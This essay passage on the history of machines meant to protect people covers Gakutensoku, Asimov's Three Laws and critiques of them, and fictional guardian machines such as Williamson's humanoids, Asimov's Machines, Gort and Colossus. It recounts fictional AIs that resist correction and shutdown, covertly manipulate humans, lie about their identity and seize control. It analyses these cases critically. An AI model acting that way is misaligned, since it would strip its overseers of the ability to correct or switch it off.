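Satō and *1928* both report that Gakutensoku went missing on a tour of Germany, while Schnapp gives no place for the disappearance. Hasegawa writes only that people say it was lost in Germany. He cites a magazine article of 1986 and a book of 1991, both by the novelist Hiroshi Aramata, who also put Nishimura into a historical fantasy. Nishimura's son, the actor Kō Nishimura, played his father in the 1988 film of that fantasy. Hasegawa thinks that books and broadcasts from the 1980s onwards drew partly on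 the memories of people like the son, so the German story may come from the family and may be true. But it appears about half a century after the event, and none of these accounts names a German city, an exhibition or a date, so the robot's fate is best treated as unknown.

The Osaka Science Museum built a full-size replica of Gakutensoku and put it on show in July 2008. Gizmodo's *Creepy 80-Year-Old Japanese Robot Brought Back to Life* mistakenly reports that the original returned from Germany to Osaka for restoration. A computer controls the replica's air cylinders, and the system cost 20 million yen, about 200,000 dollars at the time. The museum chose modern parts for reliability and built a separate model of the drum to show visitors the old method. Photographs of the original are in black and white, so most of the replica's colours come from a half-size model that the museum had displayed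 since the 1990s. The replica gives a good idea of how Gakutensoku looked, but it doesn't show how well the original worked.

### Could a friendly robot protect anyone?

Gakutensoku could not have stopped another machine, because it could not leave its desk or detect a threat. It could protect people only by influencing those who saw it. They would have to come away wanting a different kind of robot, engineers would have to build such robots, and owners would have to treat them as companions.

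One argument for this is that machines forced to work develop a grievance and act on it once they are strong and numerous enough. Frumer's summary of *R.U.R.*, with its enslaved robots, fits this pattern. If this is right, treating machines well removes their motive for revolt, which an electric fence or a rival robot cannot do.

Kind treatment can prevent a revolt only if the machines can have grievances. *R.U.R.* is awkward evidence for the idea, since Gall blames the revolt on the few robots he made more human, not on the many ordinary ones. This is a problem for Nishimura if he really hoped for robots capable of affection, because a robot that can love its owner can presumably also resent him. An engineer who built one would have made safety depend on its owner's kindness, without any way to ensure that buyers were kind.

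Schnapp's point about the mirror avoids this difficulty because it does not require the robot to feel anything. People who get used to ordering about a thing with a human face may start to see human workers the same way. That seems more plausible for the machines of 1928, none of which could resent anything. But it is mainly a reason to worry about the workers, and it offers little protection to someone who is afraid of robots.

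Kindness also does not prevent accidents or misuse. Good treatment would not have kept Alpha's pistol from burning Harry May's hand, and Mado's steel man would have robbed people however politely she spoke to it. A friendly example also has little influence on customers who want cheap labour or soldiers. Gakutensoku did no work, so a manufacturer who admired it in Kyoto would still have had the same reasons to buy a Televox.

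Schnapp's main criticism is that Nishimura kept the human form as the ideal. He also points out that Gakutensoku could not learn from heaven's laws or from anything else, because the drum fixed its behaviour, but he considers this a lesser fault. In his view, people who copy humans overestimate technology and underestimate how hard the simplest human actions are. He cites a handshake test in Darmstadt, in which 4 of 15 blindfolded people immediately recognised the grip of a humanoid robot called Elenoide as too awkward to be human. The other 11 did not, which is a better result for the robot than he implies. He would rather have faceless robots that do limited jobs, such as robot vacuum cleaners. He has a commercial interest in this view, because he co-founded a company that sells a faceless robot for carrying luggage and shopping.

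The criticism is a good one if the aim is a useful robot, but Nishimura was not trying to make one. It applies more strongly to his attempt to protect people from the threat of robots. People fear robots as rivals partly because robots look like people, and they don't fear a vacuum cleaner in that way. Nishimura gave his robot a face and outward signs of a mind, so it still invited the comparison with people that made Čapek's robots frightening.

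Another doubt is that an exhibitor can use a machine that teaches by example for his own purposes, as Mado uses hers. Korea was a Japanese colony when Gakutensoku went there, and the Kyoto exposition honoured the emperor in whose name Japan ruled Korea. A figure that favoured no race was shown to people whom the Japanese state did not treat as equals. Korean visitors could have taken it as a plea for equality or as an advertisement for harmony under Japanese rule, and nothing in the design rules out the second reading.

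It is also doubtful that Gakutensoku's example reached many of the engineers who built Japan's post-war robots. Satō traces the Japanese taste for humanoid partners back to Gakutensoku, but Hasegawa's list of sources has nothing between Nishimura's 1931 article and a 1981 magazine issue.

Scholars have also become wary of giving Japanese robots this kind of ancestry. Gray (2026) cites Jennifer Robertson's challenge to the belief that Japan is inherently "robot-loving", and Mateja Kovacic's work on how companies and government created a national robot culture, partly by giving robots cultural ancestors. A conference paper of July 2026, *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics*, argues that histories crediting Japan's success to a special readiness to see agency in non-human things served conservative rhetoric. Gakutensoku, a gentle giant with a crown of leaves,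 fits such histories easily, which is a reason to be cautious about its place in them.

Still, Nishimura's approach has a good defence. Unlike Deed's professor, he acted before anyone had a dangerous robot, while people were still deciding what robots were for. Gakutensoku gave nobody a reason to build a stronger machine in reply, and a thief could not have done much with it except exhibit it. If Nishimura persuaded nobody, people were no worse off. His approach can also be combined with firmer measures. A government that wanted to ban robot soldiers would lose nothing by exhibiting a Gakutensoku, and might find the ban easier to pass if the public had already seen a robot that was neither a servant nor a soldier.

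## Safety rules built into the robot

Isaac Asimov objected to the robot revolt because it had become a dull plot. Unlike Nishimura, who had changed what robots were for, Asimov kept them as servants and asked what a competent engineer would do before selling one. His answer, in stories he wrote from 1939 onwards, was to build rules into the robot's design that limit its behaviour. Computer scientists later examined his rules as if they were a specification, and many of the faults they listed had already appeared in his plots.

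### Hilts, banisters and safety valves

In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) wrote that he had grown tired of the stock plot of the 1920s magazines, in which people created robots that destroyed their creators. He traced the plot to *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, and resented its moral, that people should have left the knowledge alone. He pointed out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wires have insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. Robots are manufactured too, so he argued that their makers would also fit them with safeguards, which might not be perfect but would be as good as people could make them.

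A safeguard on a machine that makes its own decisions is harder to design than the comparison with a hilt suggests. A hilt protects a hand without having to recognise it, but the machine has to distinguish people, dangers and orders from everything else around it. Many of Asimov's plots depend on a robot getting one of these wrong.

Asimov called the public's fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex". In his comic story "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942), a robot designed for work on the moon gets lost on Earth. People run away and one man shoots at it, though it is only trying to find its equipment before it falls behind its quota. The phrase makes the fear sound like an illness, which is a reasonable description of how people react to AL-76. But Asimov later had a character use the phrase to dismiss a warning that proves correct.

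Isaac Asimov wrote his first robot story, "Robbie", in 1939, and Super Science Stories published it in 1940 as "Strange Playfellow". Robbie is a nursemaid who cannot speak. In the revised version that Asimov (1950) included in *I, Robot*, the mother of the girl he looks after fears that "some little jigger will come loose" and send him berserk. Her husband answers that the First Law of Robotics makes it impossible for a robot to harm a human being, because the robot would stop working long before that Law could fail. He also has an engineer overhaul Robbie twice a year. Asimov added the Law only when he revised the story; in 1940 he had just assumed that the makers would have put in some safeguard.

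Robbie, Asimov's first robot, snatches a girl from the path of a tractor, which makes him a small-scale example of a machine that protects people from other machines. Clarke (1993) notes in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that Robbie knocks the breath out of her by not slowing down, so even this rescue requires him to accept a small harm to prevent a large one.

### John Campbell and the Three Laws

In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, Asimov explained that his robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it", since their makers had engineered them to meet safety standards. John W. Campbell, his editor at Astounding Science-Fiction, put these standards into words as the Laws of Robotics during a conversation on 23 December 1940. Asimov credited Campbell with the Laws, but Campbell replied that he had only picked them out of Asimov's stories. A friend of Asimov's later suggested that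 the two men had produced them together, and Asimov gladly agreed.

All three Laws first appeared together when Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, had an engineer count them off on his fingers:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must obey orders from human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

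Asimov took the idea for the inaction clause from a poem by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough. It satirizes people who think that not killing is enough and that they need not try too hard to keep anyone alive.

### How "Runaround" turns the Laws into forces

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are worded as a strict ranking, but in "Runaround" they work more like forces. Each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the strength of that potential depends on the situation and the model of robot.

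Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury, where the equipment that protects them from the sun is failing because it needs selenium. Donovan casually tells their robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not returned. When the engineers find him, he is running in circles around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. Volcanic gas nearby contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, and Speedy is mostly iron. Donovan gave the order as a matter of routine, so its pull is weak. The manufacturer has also strengthened the Third Law in this model, which is as expensive as a battleship. The pull of the order is the same everywhere, but the push of the danger grows as Speedy approaches the gas. He therefore moves forward until the two are equal, and backs away if he gets any closer. Nothing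 prevents him from moving sideways, so he can circle at that distance forever.

Powell first suggests that the engineers "set a robot to catch a robot," and he orders one of six old robots left at the station to bring Speedy back, by force if necessary. But the old robots walk at four miles an hour, too slow to catch Speedy, who runs at sixty. They also will not move without a person on their shoulders. Their makers added this safeguard to try to prevent a ban on robots on Earth, but Donovan remarks that it did not help. The men therefore have to ride out too, in suits that protect them from direct sunlight for only twenty minutes.

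Donovan then proposes to increase D. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, where the heat breaks it down and releases carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats, the gas drifts away, and he returns to his circle. More acid would only have moved the point of balance.

The First Law finally frees Speedy. Powell walks into the sunlight until he has gone too far to get back alone, then calls for help. The old robot starts towards him without a rider and keeps coming when he orders it to stay away, because the First Law outweighs both the need for a rider and the order. Powell is still backing away from it when Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in about forty-two minutes.

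The Laws protected the men less well than this suggests. Nobody could switch Speedy off or call him back, and Powell regained control only by risking his life. Speedy had also endangered both men for hours by staying away, and the First Law had no effect, evidently because nobody had told him what the selenium was for. The Laws as worded rank obedience above survival, so he should never have circled at all. The manufacturer had made him somewhat less obedient to protect an expensive product, because under a strict ranking anyone could destroy a robot with a careless remark. A buyer who had read only the three Laws would not have known about this change.

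Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. In Asimov's later novels, advanced robots escape such deadlocks by choosing at random. A random choice would free a robot caught between two equal orders, but if Speedy had chosen the pool, he might have corroded before he got back.

### What happens when someone removes half a Law

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), physicists at a research station work for short periods in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them but strong enough to destroy a robot's brain. The robots keep rushing in to drag them out, arguing that a man might forget the time and stay too long. The government therefore orders a dozen robots whose First Law only forbids them to harm a human being. It keeps the order secret because it has been defending robots to the public by saying that every one has an unbreakable First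 Law.

An exasperated physicist swears heavily at one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 unaltered robots of the same model and lying about its identity.

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, sees that the remaining half of the Law depends on the missing half. An altered robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was fast enough to catch it, and so do no harm by letting go. It could then decide not to catch the weight, because gravity would be doing the harm. Her colleague Peter Bogert has already told her that she has a Frankenstein complex.

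Calvin tests all 63 robots by dropping a weight towards a seated man and knocking it aside at the last moment. The unaltered robots have to jump forward to save him. Nestor 10 does not have to, but it jumps in all ten trials. She then tells the robots that electric cables between them and the man will kill any robot that touches them. She expects 62 robots to run to their deaths and one to stay seated. All 63 stay seated, because one of them had suggested the night before that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody and should preserve itself for someone it can save. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10 made the suggestion. The argument is quite good, and it stops the other robots from acting on the First Law without altering the Law in any of them.

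For her last test, Calvin takes the man's place and has the robots told that gamma rays will block their way. They are actually harmless heat rays, but only Nestor 10 has learned enough physics at the station to tell the difference. It gives itself away by starting forward, then grabs Calvin so that nobody can report finding it. The physicist stops it with a burst of real gamma rays, using the same weakness that led the customer to alter the Law.

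Calvin thinks what remained of the First Law was holding the robot back even then. She also believes every robot would resent taking orders from weaker, slower beings if the First Law did not prevent it. Asimov had given up mindless revolts, but in this story he kept the possibility of a revolt with a motive. Calvin wanted to destroy all 63 robots at the start, but Bogert refused because they cost $30,000 each.

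### Vague words and ignorant robots

Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, treated the stories as a long thought experiment and sorted the problems in them by type. Many come from ambiguous words, as when a man tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly" and the robot, which is much stronger than he is, bends it and ruins an experiment. The word "harm" causes more serious problems. A mind-reading robot decides that disappointment is a harm and tells people whatever they want to hear, which doesn't keep them safe. The First Law also protects an attacker as much as his victims, and as worded it gives no guidance on what to do when one man threatens many.

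A robot can take part in a killing without breaking any Law if it doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. In one novel, a murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it, and neither knows enough to refuse. A character complains that the First Law really forbids only what a robot knows would injure someone. Clarke adds his own example, in which an intruder could tell a robot guard to wait until further notice, and the guard might then stand by while the intruder hurt people.

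The most dangerous word in the Laws may be "human". Clarke points out that a designer could define it by skin colour or accent. A robot with a narrow enough definition could obey all three Laws while killing everyone outside it. Domin wanted national robots that would hate one another. With such a definition, a government could build national robots that were loyal to its own people and did not count foreigners as human. Better engineering would not prevent this, because the robots would be working as their owner intended.

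Clarke suspected that some of these weaknesses would affect any set of laws for robots. Closing a gap usually means adding a clause, but the original laws were appealing because there were only three.

### Could anyone build such a rule?

As Asimov wanted, his Laws changed how fiction portrayed robots. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, observed that because of him, stories about robots turning mindlessly on their masters had almost disappeared. But Asimov never had to explain how to build a Law into a brain. Klass (1983), in *The Artificial Alien*, quotes a character in a 1982 Robert Heinlein novel who remembers reading the robot stories as a student and asks, "in practice, how could you do it?"

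Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, made an early attempt to explain how a machine could learn rules that nobody had given it. *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, which he read in New York in 1952 and published in 1956, describes a machine with two built-in desires, to play a game such as chess and to win it. Its first moves are almost random, and its opponent refuses to go on whenever it makes an illegal one, which counts as failure because the machine wants to play. Failure disrupts the internal state that led to the move, while success leaves that state unchanged. A memory of about 10<sup>13</sup> bits (a little over a terabyte) records which conduct led to which result. Over many games the machine infers the rules, using the same circuits with which it learns to play well.

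McCulloch called this machine "ethical" because its conduct develops through dealings with others and serves a purpose they share. He called a machine "moral" if the rules are programmed into it, and "virtuous" if its wiring lets it play only by the rules. Asimov's robots are probably closest to the virtuous kind. The ethical machine can learn Go or any other game, but the rules it infers are never certain. In chess, it may conclude that nobody can move two pieces at once, until its opponent castles. If an opponent cheats consistently, it learns the cheating as a rule.

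McCulloch used his chess-playing machines to explain how values arise. He did not offer them as a safeguard, and they would make a poor one. The only penalty for bad conduct is that the other player leaves, which matters only to a machine that needs a willing partner. Mado's steel man could rob people without their cooperation. McCulloch also limited his model to two players, because among three, any two can combine against the third.

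Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to give part of Asimov's First Law an exact meaning for software that plans its own actions. They imagined a program that someone tells to free some disk space, and that does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Their remedy was two kinds of constraint:

- "Dont-disturb" protects a condition C throughout the plan. If C is true of some item at the start, it must still be true of that item after every step.
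- "Restore" is weaker. C may become false along the way, but the program must make it true again by the end unless the user's goal rules that out.

The first kind of constraint overrides the user's orders, and the second yields to them. Suppose C is the condition that a file still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the program checks whether the deletion would make C false. If so, it can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free the space. The check is quick because the program compares each effect of a new action with each constraint, without examining every possible plan.

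This is much clearer than "harm", but somebody has to list in advance everything worth protecting. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the program knows everything relevant about its surroundings and that nothing else is changing them, which rules out the presence of a second machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, wrote a 2001 book on "Friendly AI". The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) quotes his view that the content of a machine's values is "only a very small part" of the design. He cared more about an architecture that would let the machine keep learning, partly by asking its programmers about real and imagined cases. The Three Laws fall short by this standard because they consist only of content. They specify what a robot should do about harm but give it no way to discover that it has misunderstood the word "harm".

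Yudkowsky also thought it "outright silly" to expect resentment from a machine, because people evolved that emotion while competing for food, mates and status. If he is right, Calvin misdescribed the danger, and a rule that suppresses a robot's resentment would not stop it from doing harm without resentment. The New Atlantis objects that programmers cannot tell whether a machine has learned to be friendly unless they already know which behaviour is friendly, a question Yudkowsky had set aside. That is a real difficulty, but people can often recognise a mistake they could not have ruled out in advance, as Donovan did when he saw that something was wrong with Speedy without having a theory of harm.

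### Machines built without the rule

A built-in rule makes safe, at best, only the machine that has it, and somebody can still build a machine without it. Mado had the blueprints for her steel man and would have left the First Law out, and safe robots elsewhere would not have changed what hers did.

Clarke noticed that Asimov's stories depend on an unstated assumption that every robot is subject to the Laws, and he wrote out the missing rules. His "Meta-Law" forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the Laws, and his "Procreation Law" forbids it to help design or make a robot that is not subject to them. These rules would stop a law-abiding robot from building a lawless one, but they would not stop a person from doing so. Clarke accepted that it would have to be illegal for people to make such robots. Enforcing that ban would require factory inspections. Governments may also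 want exceptions to the Laws, and in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" the government orders one.

The inaction clause can also protect people from other machines. A robot with the complete First Law must step in if it sees another machine about to hurt someone, which makes it a counter-machine even if nobody planned it as one. It has to be nearby, understand what is happening and be strong enough to stop the other machine. It must also believe that it has a chance of succeeding. Calvin's 62 unaltered robots stayed in their seats after Nestor 10 persuaded them that they had no chance.

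Owners also have reasons to want the clause removed. The physicists found it a nuisance. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints so that a program would prevent violations by others as well as its own, which they called "vigilance". They predicted that users would find this extremely annoying. A program might also tidy up after someone who was still working, or neglect useful work to keep watching for dangers it might be able to prevent. If customers could choose, many would probably buy a harmless robot that does not rescue anyone, which would not protect against other people's machines.

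The clause also covers harm that doesn't come from machines. A robot that may not allow people to come to harm has a reason to stop them from smoking, climbing mountains or going to war. Asimov explored this possibility in "The Evitable Conflict", as did Jack Williamson, more grimly, in "With Folded Hands".

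## Guardian machines with power over people

Between 1947 and 1966, four works of fiction extended the idea of machines that keep people from harm to guardian machines, which have authority or force over people as well as over other machines. The works differ on whether such a guardian would be a rescue or a disaster, but in all four, people can no longer switch it off.

### Williamson's humanoids

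Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) begins in a small town where a man named Underhill sells clumsy household androids. He finds a new shop run by small black machines called humanoids. Their motto, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain, the Central, senses and acts through them from the planet Wing IV, 109 light years away. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, ruin their competitors and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for total service.

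The humanoids watch everyone and act on any danger to a person. They take away Underhill's tools, his wife's needles and his son's football. They remove novels about unhappy people, and they ban sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Nobody can open a door or turn on a bath tap without them. They may injure someone only to prevent a greater injury to someone else, and they do not punish. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid standing in for the police asks him to be more careful and says police will not be needed once every human being is "completely supervised". People who stay unhappy get drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. Astounding Science Fiction (1947), which first printed the story, put a moral under the title: serving and obeying mankind was good, but protecting it meant destroying it.

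Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-intentioned inventions might end in disaster. He had also begun a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand radiation, heat and cold, which made him think about how inferior people were to machines. The theme he wrote in his notes was that the perfect machine would be perfectly destructive.

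He noticed a more personal source only much later. He spent his first three years on a ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors and scorpions on the mud floor. His mother kept him in a crib long after he needed to get out and crawl. This kind of protection is hard to argue with because the scorpions were real, but he said it left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection".

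In 1983 Williamson told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the humanoids remove the threat of interplanetary war but cause mental and physical stagnation. He also saw them as a metaphor for a society that increasingly limits individual freedom as its technology advances. The story won a Hall of Fame award from the Libertarian Futurist Society in 2018, and Stoddard wrote the society's appreciation of it, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*. Williamson was not entirely a libertarian, however, and told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

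### Asimov's Machines

The guardians in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are much gentler. Each of the world's four regions has a Machine, an enormous calculating robot that plans the region's economy. The Machines watch production, trade and the people who manage them, and respond to anything that might harm humanity as a whole. Officially they only give advice. Stephen Byerley, who co-ordinates the world government, notices small failures: steelmakers have produced 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine has fallen behind. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of influential people who resent the Machines, of ignoring the advice in order to discredit it.

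Susan Calvin, whom Byerley consults, disagrees with him and thinks the Machines cause the failures deliberately, each time reducing the influence of a member of the Society. When an executive disobeys, the Machine adds this to its data, estimates how far he will stray next time, and shifts its answer by that amount so that his disobedience produces the intended result. On her theory, the First Law has become a duty to humanity, and the Machines protect themselves first because losing them would do humanity the most harm. They may hurt an individual only slightly, and only to spare a greater number. Byerley wants to outlaw the Society, but Calvin predicts that the Machines will keep blocking him.

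Calvin admits that this is a guess, and nobody can check it. People designed each Machine in ten steps, using one robot brain at each step to help design a more complicated one, and no human can now inspect the result. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen about a hundredfold since the Machine's first years, to nearly a tenth of one per cent of turnover. The official in charge attributes the rise to growth, and Calvin would presumably attribute it to the Machine's strategy. The figures could look much the same if the Machine were simply getting worse.

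Byerley calls the situation "horrible" and Calvin answers that it may be "wonderful". Asimov, who had spent ten years arguing that robots were not monsters, gives her the last word. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Asimov's world and Williamson's grow out of the same basic rules. In both, the machines also count unhappiness as a harm. The humanoids operate on unhappy people, while Asimov's Machines keep people from learning something that might make them unhappy. Asimov's people are far better off, since they keep their knives, their novels and their jobs, but unlike the people in Underhill's town, most of them don't know that machines are in charge.

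### Robot police and a missile computer

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), directed by Robert Wise from a script by Edmund North, a visitor called Klaatu lands in Washington with Gort, a silent robot about 2.4 metres tall. In his closing speech, which IMDb reproduces, Klaatu explains that the other planets have created a race of robot policemen, who patrol in spaceships and act automatically against any aggressor at the first sign of violence. The planets have given the robots "absolute power over us" in matters of aggression and cannot take it back. Klaatu says the planets don't mind how people run the Earth, but he warns that if people extend their violence to other planets, the Earth will become a burned-out cinder.

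The film-makers meant the film as a plea for peace during the Korean War. Its title refers to Klaatu cutting off electricity around the world, which TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* describes as a show of "non-violent power". Yet the film ends with a threat to kill everybody, and SF Encyclopedia's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* remarks that its ethics might be thought "intemperate". Hollywood's censors let the robots keep their power to destroy the Earth, but they would not let Gort bring the dead Klaatu back to life, because they held that only God could do that. The film-makers therefore had Klaatu explain that he had revived only for a limited time.

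In Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master", the 1940 story behind the film, the robot turns out to be the visitor's master. North made Gort a policeman instead, but a policeman whom nobody can dismiss is not very different from a master. The plot doesn't quite fit the speech, however, because Gort obeys a command. After soldiers shoot Klaatu, Gort kills two guards and seems ready to go on, until Helen Benson repeats three words that Klaatu has taught her. Perhaps the planets allow such commands in small matters and have none for a war in space, but any aggressor who heard about the three words would start looking for others.

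The British novelist D. F. Jones, a former naval officer, gave a computer similar power in *Colossus* (1966). In the novel, the American government puts the machine in sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain, where no enemy can reach it. Colossus analyses military intelligence and can launch an attack by itself if it detects a threat. The novel exaggerates the defence policy of the time, when both superpowers kept missiles ready to fire within minutes.

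Soon after its designer, Charles Forbin, switches it on, Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a link with it. The two governments become alarmed and cut the link, and the machines fire missiles to make them restore it. The machines then abolish war by threatening everybody. Forbin and his colleagues secretly try to disarm the warheads, but Colossus finds out.

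### What happens when weapons are automatic

Of the four, Williamson's humanoids come closest to protective machines in the strict sense, because they were built in response to dangerous machines. Their inventor, Sledge, created them after war machines had devastated Wing IV, and he tried to make sure that nobody could ever use the humanoids for war or crime. Asimov's Machines, Klaatu's robots and, at first, Colossus protect against wars that people start.

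When weapons act by themselves, a guardian has to deal with the danger from machines and the danger from people together. War on Wing IV became too fast for human soldiers, so governments sent machines. To prevent such a war, a guardian has to stop the machines, and to keep them stopped it has to restrain the people who build and send them. The two dangers also overlap in Jones's novel, where the missile computers Colossus and Guardian each defend one country and threaten the other. The governments discover too late that people need protection from their own country's computer as well as the foreign one.

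A guardian also has to be as fast as the weapons, which leaves little time to find out what has happened. The last war on Wing IV probably began with a laboratory accident. Someone experimenting with a new kind of radiation set off a deposit of heavy ore and blew himself up. His country's surviving forces struck back at their supposed attackers, and within a year most life on the planet was gone. A robot policeman that acts at the first sign of violence could make the same mistake, and by Klaatu's account nobody would have the authority to make it wait.

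### Three steps to a permanent guardian

The argument for each of these guardians is roughly that a neutral machine can be trusted with weapons that can destroy a world, while people cannot. The machine must be impossible to switch off, because anyone who wants a war would begin by switching it off.

Byerley makes a good case for distrusting people. He reviews centuries of wars over dynasties, religion and colonies. Each conflict seemed inevitable, and fighting never settled it. It ended when circumstances changed and people stopped caring. Now that there are atomic weapons, humanity may not survive the next conflict long enough for that to happen. When *Colossus* appeared, governments had gone 21 years without using a nuclear weapon in war, but that is weak evidence against him. If the risk had been one per cent a year, an illustrative figure, they would have had about an 81 per cent chance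 of getting through those years safely. Over a century, the same yearly risk would give a 63 per cent chance of war.

But distrust of people is also a reason to distrust the guardian, because people design it. Sledge admits that he came out of the war almost insane and trusted machines because he no longer trusted people. Colossus is the product of an arms race. Someone who thinks people are too dangerous to hold such weapons could also conclude that there should be fewer of them.

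A machine that is neutral in the sense of having no territorial aims or grudges still needs a definition of harm or aggression, and somebody has to supply it. Klaatu's planets wrote theirs before Earth had any say, and offer Earth a choice between joining and "obliteration". A guardian is also unlikely to be neutral about its own survival. The Society for Humanity is in effect a political opposition, and if Calvin is right, its members lose their positions because they oppose the Machines. Colossus becomes neutral between America and the Soviet Union only when it stops obeying either.

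Even if people are dangerous and the machine is fair, it is enough that no country can switch it off alone. Klaatu's planets could have kept the right to disband their robots by unanimous vote. An aggressor would be unlikely to win that vote, because its intended victim would have to agree. The safeguard could still fail, since governments can be bribed or conquered, but it leaves a way to correct a mistake.

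### Sledge tries to undo his work

Sledge had sensible reasons for leaving no such way. While he was designing his machines, politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted ones for looting other planets. He therefore based the Central's whole system of relays on the Prime Directive and built the Central to defend the Directive against everybody. He also exempted himself, so the humanoids could not touch him, enter a place where he was or interfere with what he did unless he asked them to.

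Sledge stayed at the Central for years, pleased with his work. He learned that something was wrong only when a stranger got through the defences and tried to shoot him. The humanoids then told him that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy, and that others had already tried to kill him. When he next saw the stranger, the man was lying in bed with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids. Sledge was unlikely to hear complaints, because the humanoids treated complaining as an illness and cured it.

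Williamson found that even readers could have trouble telling whether such a guardian had won. He had planned to end his sequel, *The Humanoids*, from the point of view of people the machines had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He published an ambiguous ending instead, and told McCaffery that he saw reviews from about 50 newspapers and that no two reviewers interpreted it the same way.

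Sledge toured the planet and found people sitting idle in comfortable prisons. He decided to amend the Directive so that they could work, play and take risks if they wished. But when he tried to change the relays, the humanoids overpowered him and put him on a ship leaving the planet. His exemption ranked below the Directive, so it did not protect him.

What he did next mostly helped the humanoids:

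- He tried three times to return with weapons, but patrol ships stopped him. On the last occasion they took his ship and operated on his companions.
- He published his physics on other worlds so that people there could defend themselves. The humanoids considered anyone who knew such dangerous physics to be in special need of protection, and always arrived before the defences were ready.
- In Underhill's garage apartment, he built a device that would set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV. Its beam had no effect, because the humanoids had learned how to shield the Central by studying equipment worn by the man who tried to shoot him. They had known about the device all along and let him finish it because they would eventually need fusion power themselves.

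Sledge collapses and gives up his exemption. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up with no idea that he invented them.

The humanoids' designer wrote a rule that they applied more thoroughly than he had intended, an ordinary mistake of the kind people discover when they try out a first version. He could have repaired it if the Central had been an ordinary machine. But a lock that keeps everyone away from the relays stops a designer who wants to correct his mistake as well as a thief, since both want to change the same parts. A vote by everyone on Wing IV would not have helped much either, unless something had stopped the humanoids from operating on the voters.

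### A threat that nobody can call off

There is still a serious argument for a guardian like Gort. Once a planet has attacked its neighbour, destroying the attacker won't bring anyone back to life, so a human commander might well decide against it. An aggressor who expects this has less to fear. If nobody can call off the punishment, the threat becomes believable, and the robots may never have to carry it out.

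The more severe the punishment, the less certain it has to be to deter an attack. Suppose an aggressor would gain G if it escaped punishment and lose L if it did not, and that p is the probability of punishment. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain when pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L). If the loss would equal the gain, the aggressor has to think punishment more likely than not. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, a probability of 0.1 per cent is enough. Klaatu's penalty is so severe that it should deter any rational government even if the planets could usually call the robots off. A milder penalty would need to be more certain, but if a robot imposed it by mistake, there would be survivors who could object.

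This defence of permanence does not apply to guardians that prevent trouble without threatening anybody, so their permanence needs some other justification. Deterrence works only on people who know about the threat, which is why Klaatu travels to Earth to announce it. Asimov's Machines work in secret, so they deter nobody, and the humanoids take knives away instead of threatening the people who might use them.

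Even Gort's rules need not be permanent. Deterrence requires that nobody can halt the punishment in the hours after an attack, but the planets could still revise the definition of an attack if every amendment took effect ten years after they publicly adopted it. An amendment would then come too late to save an aggressor from punishment, but the planets could still use one to correct a badly written rule. Sledge, who wanted only an amendment, would probably have accepted the wait. A time limit on the guardian itself, as in the temporary "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed, serves a similar purpose, although an aggressor might wait for it to expire.

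## Programs written to hunt other programs

The first counter-machine known to have run was Reaper, a small computer program. Ray Tomlinson, an American engineer best known for inventing network email, wrote it in the early 1970s to find and end copies of another program, Creeper. Reaper had at most 28 computers to search, and their operators had agreed to the experiment. People later tried the idea on the open internet, with much worse results, by releasing counter-worms, which are worms meant to remove another worm or close the weakness it uses.

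### Creeper and Reaper

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at BBN, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that was developing an operating system called TENEX. He was working on a way to move programs between computers over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson explained the purpose in a 2014 interview, which OSnews republished after his death: a program might move to the west coast, where it was early morning and the computers were less busy, or to whichever computer held the data it needed. Creeper showed that this could be done. It printed "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can", moved to another computer and removed itself from the previous one.

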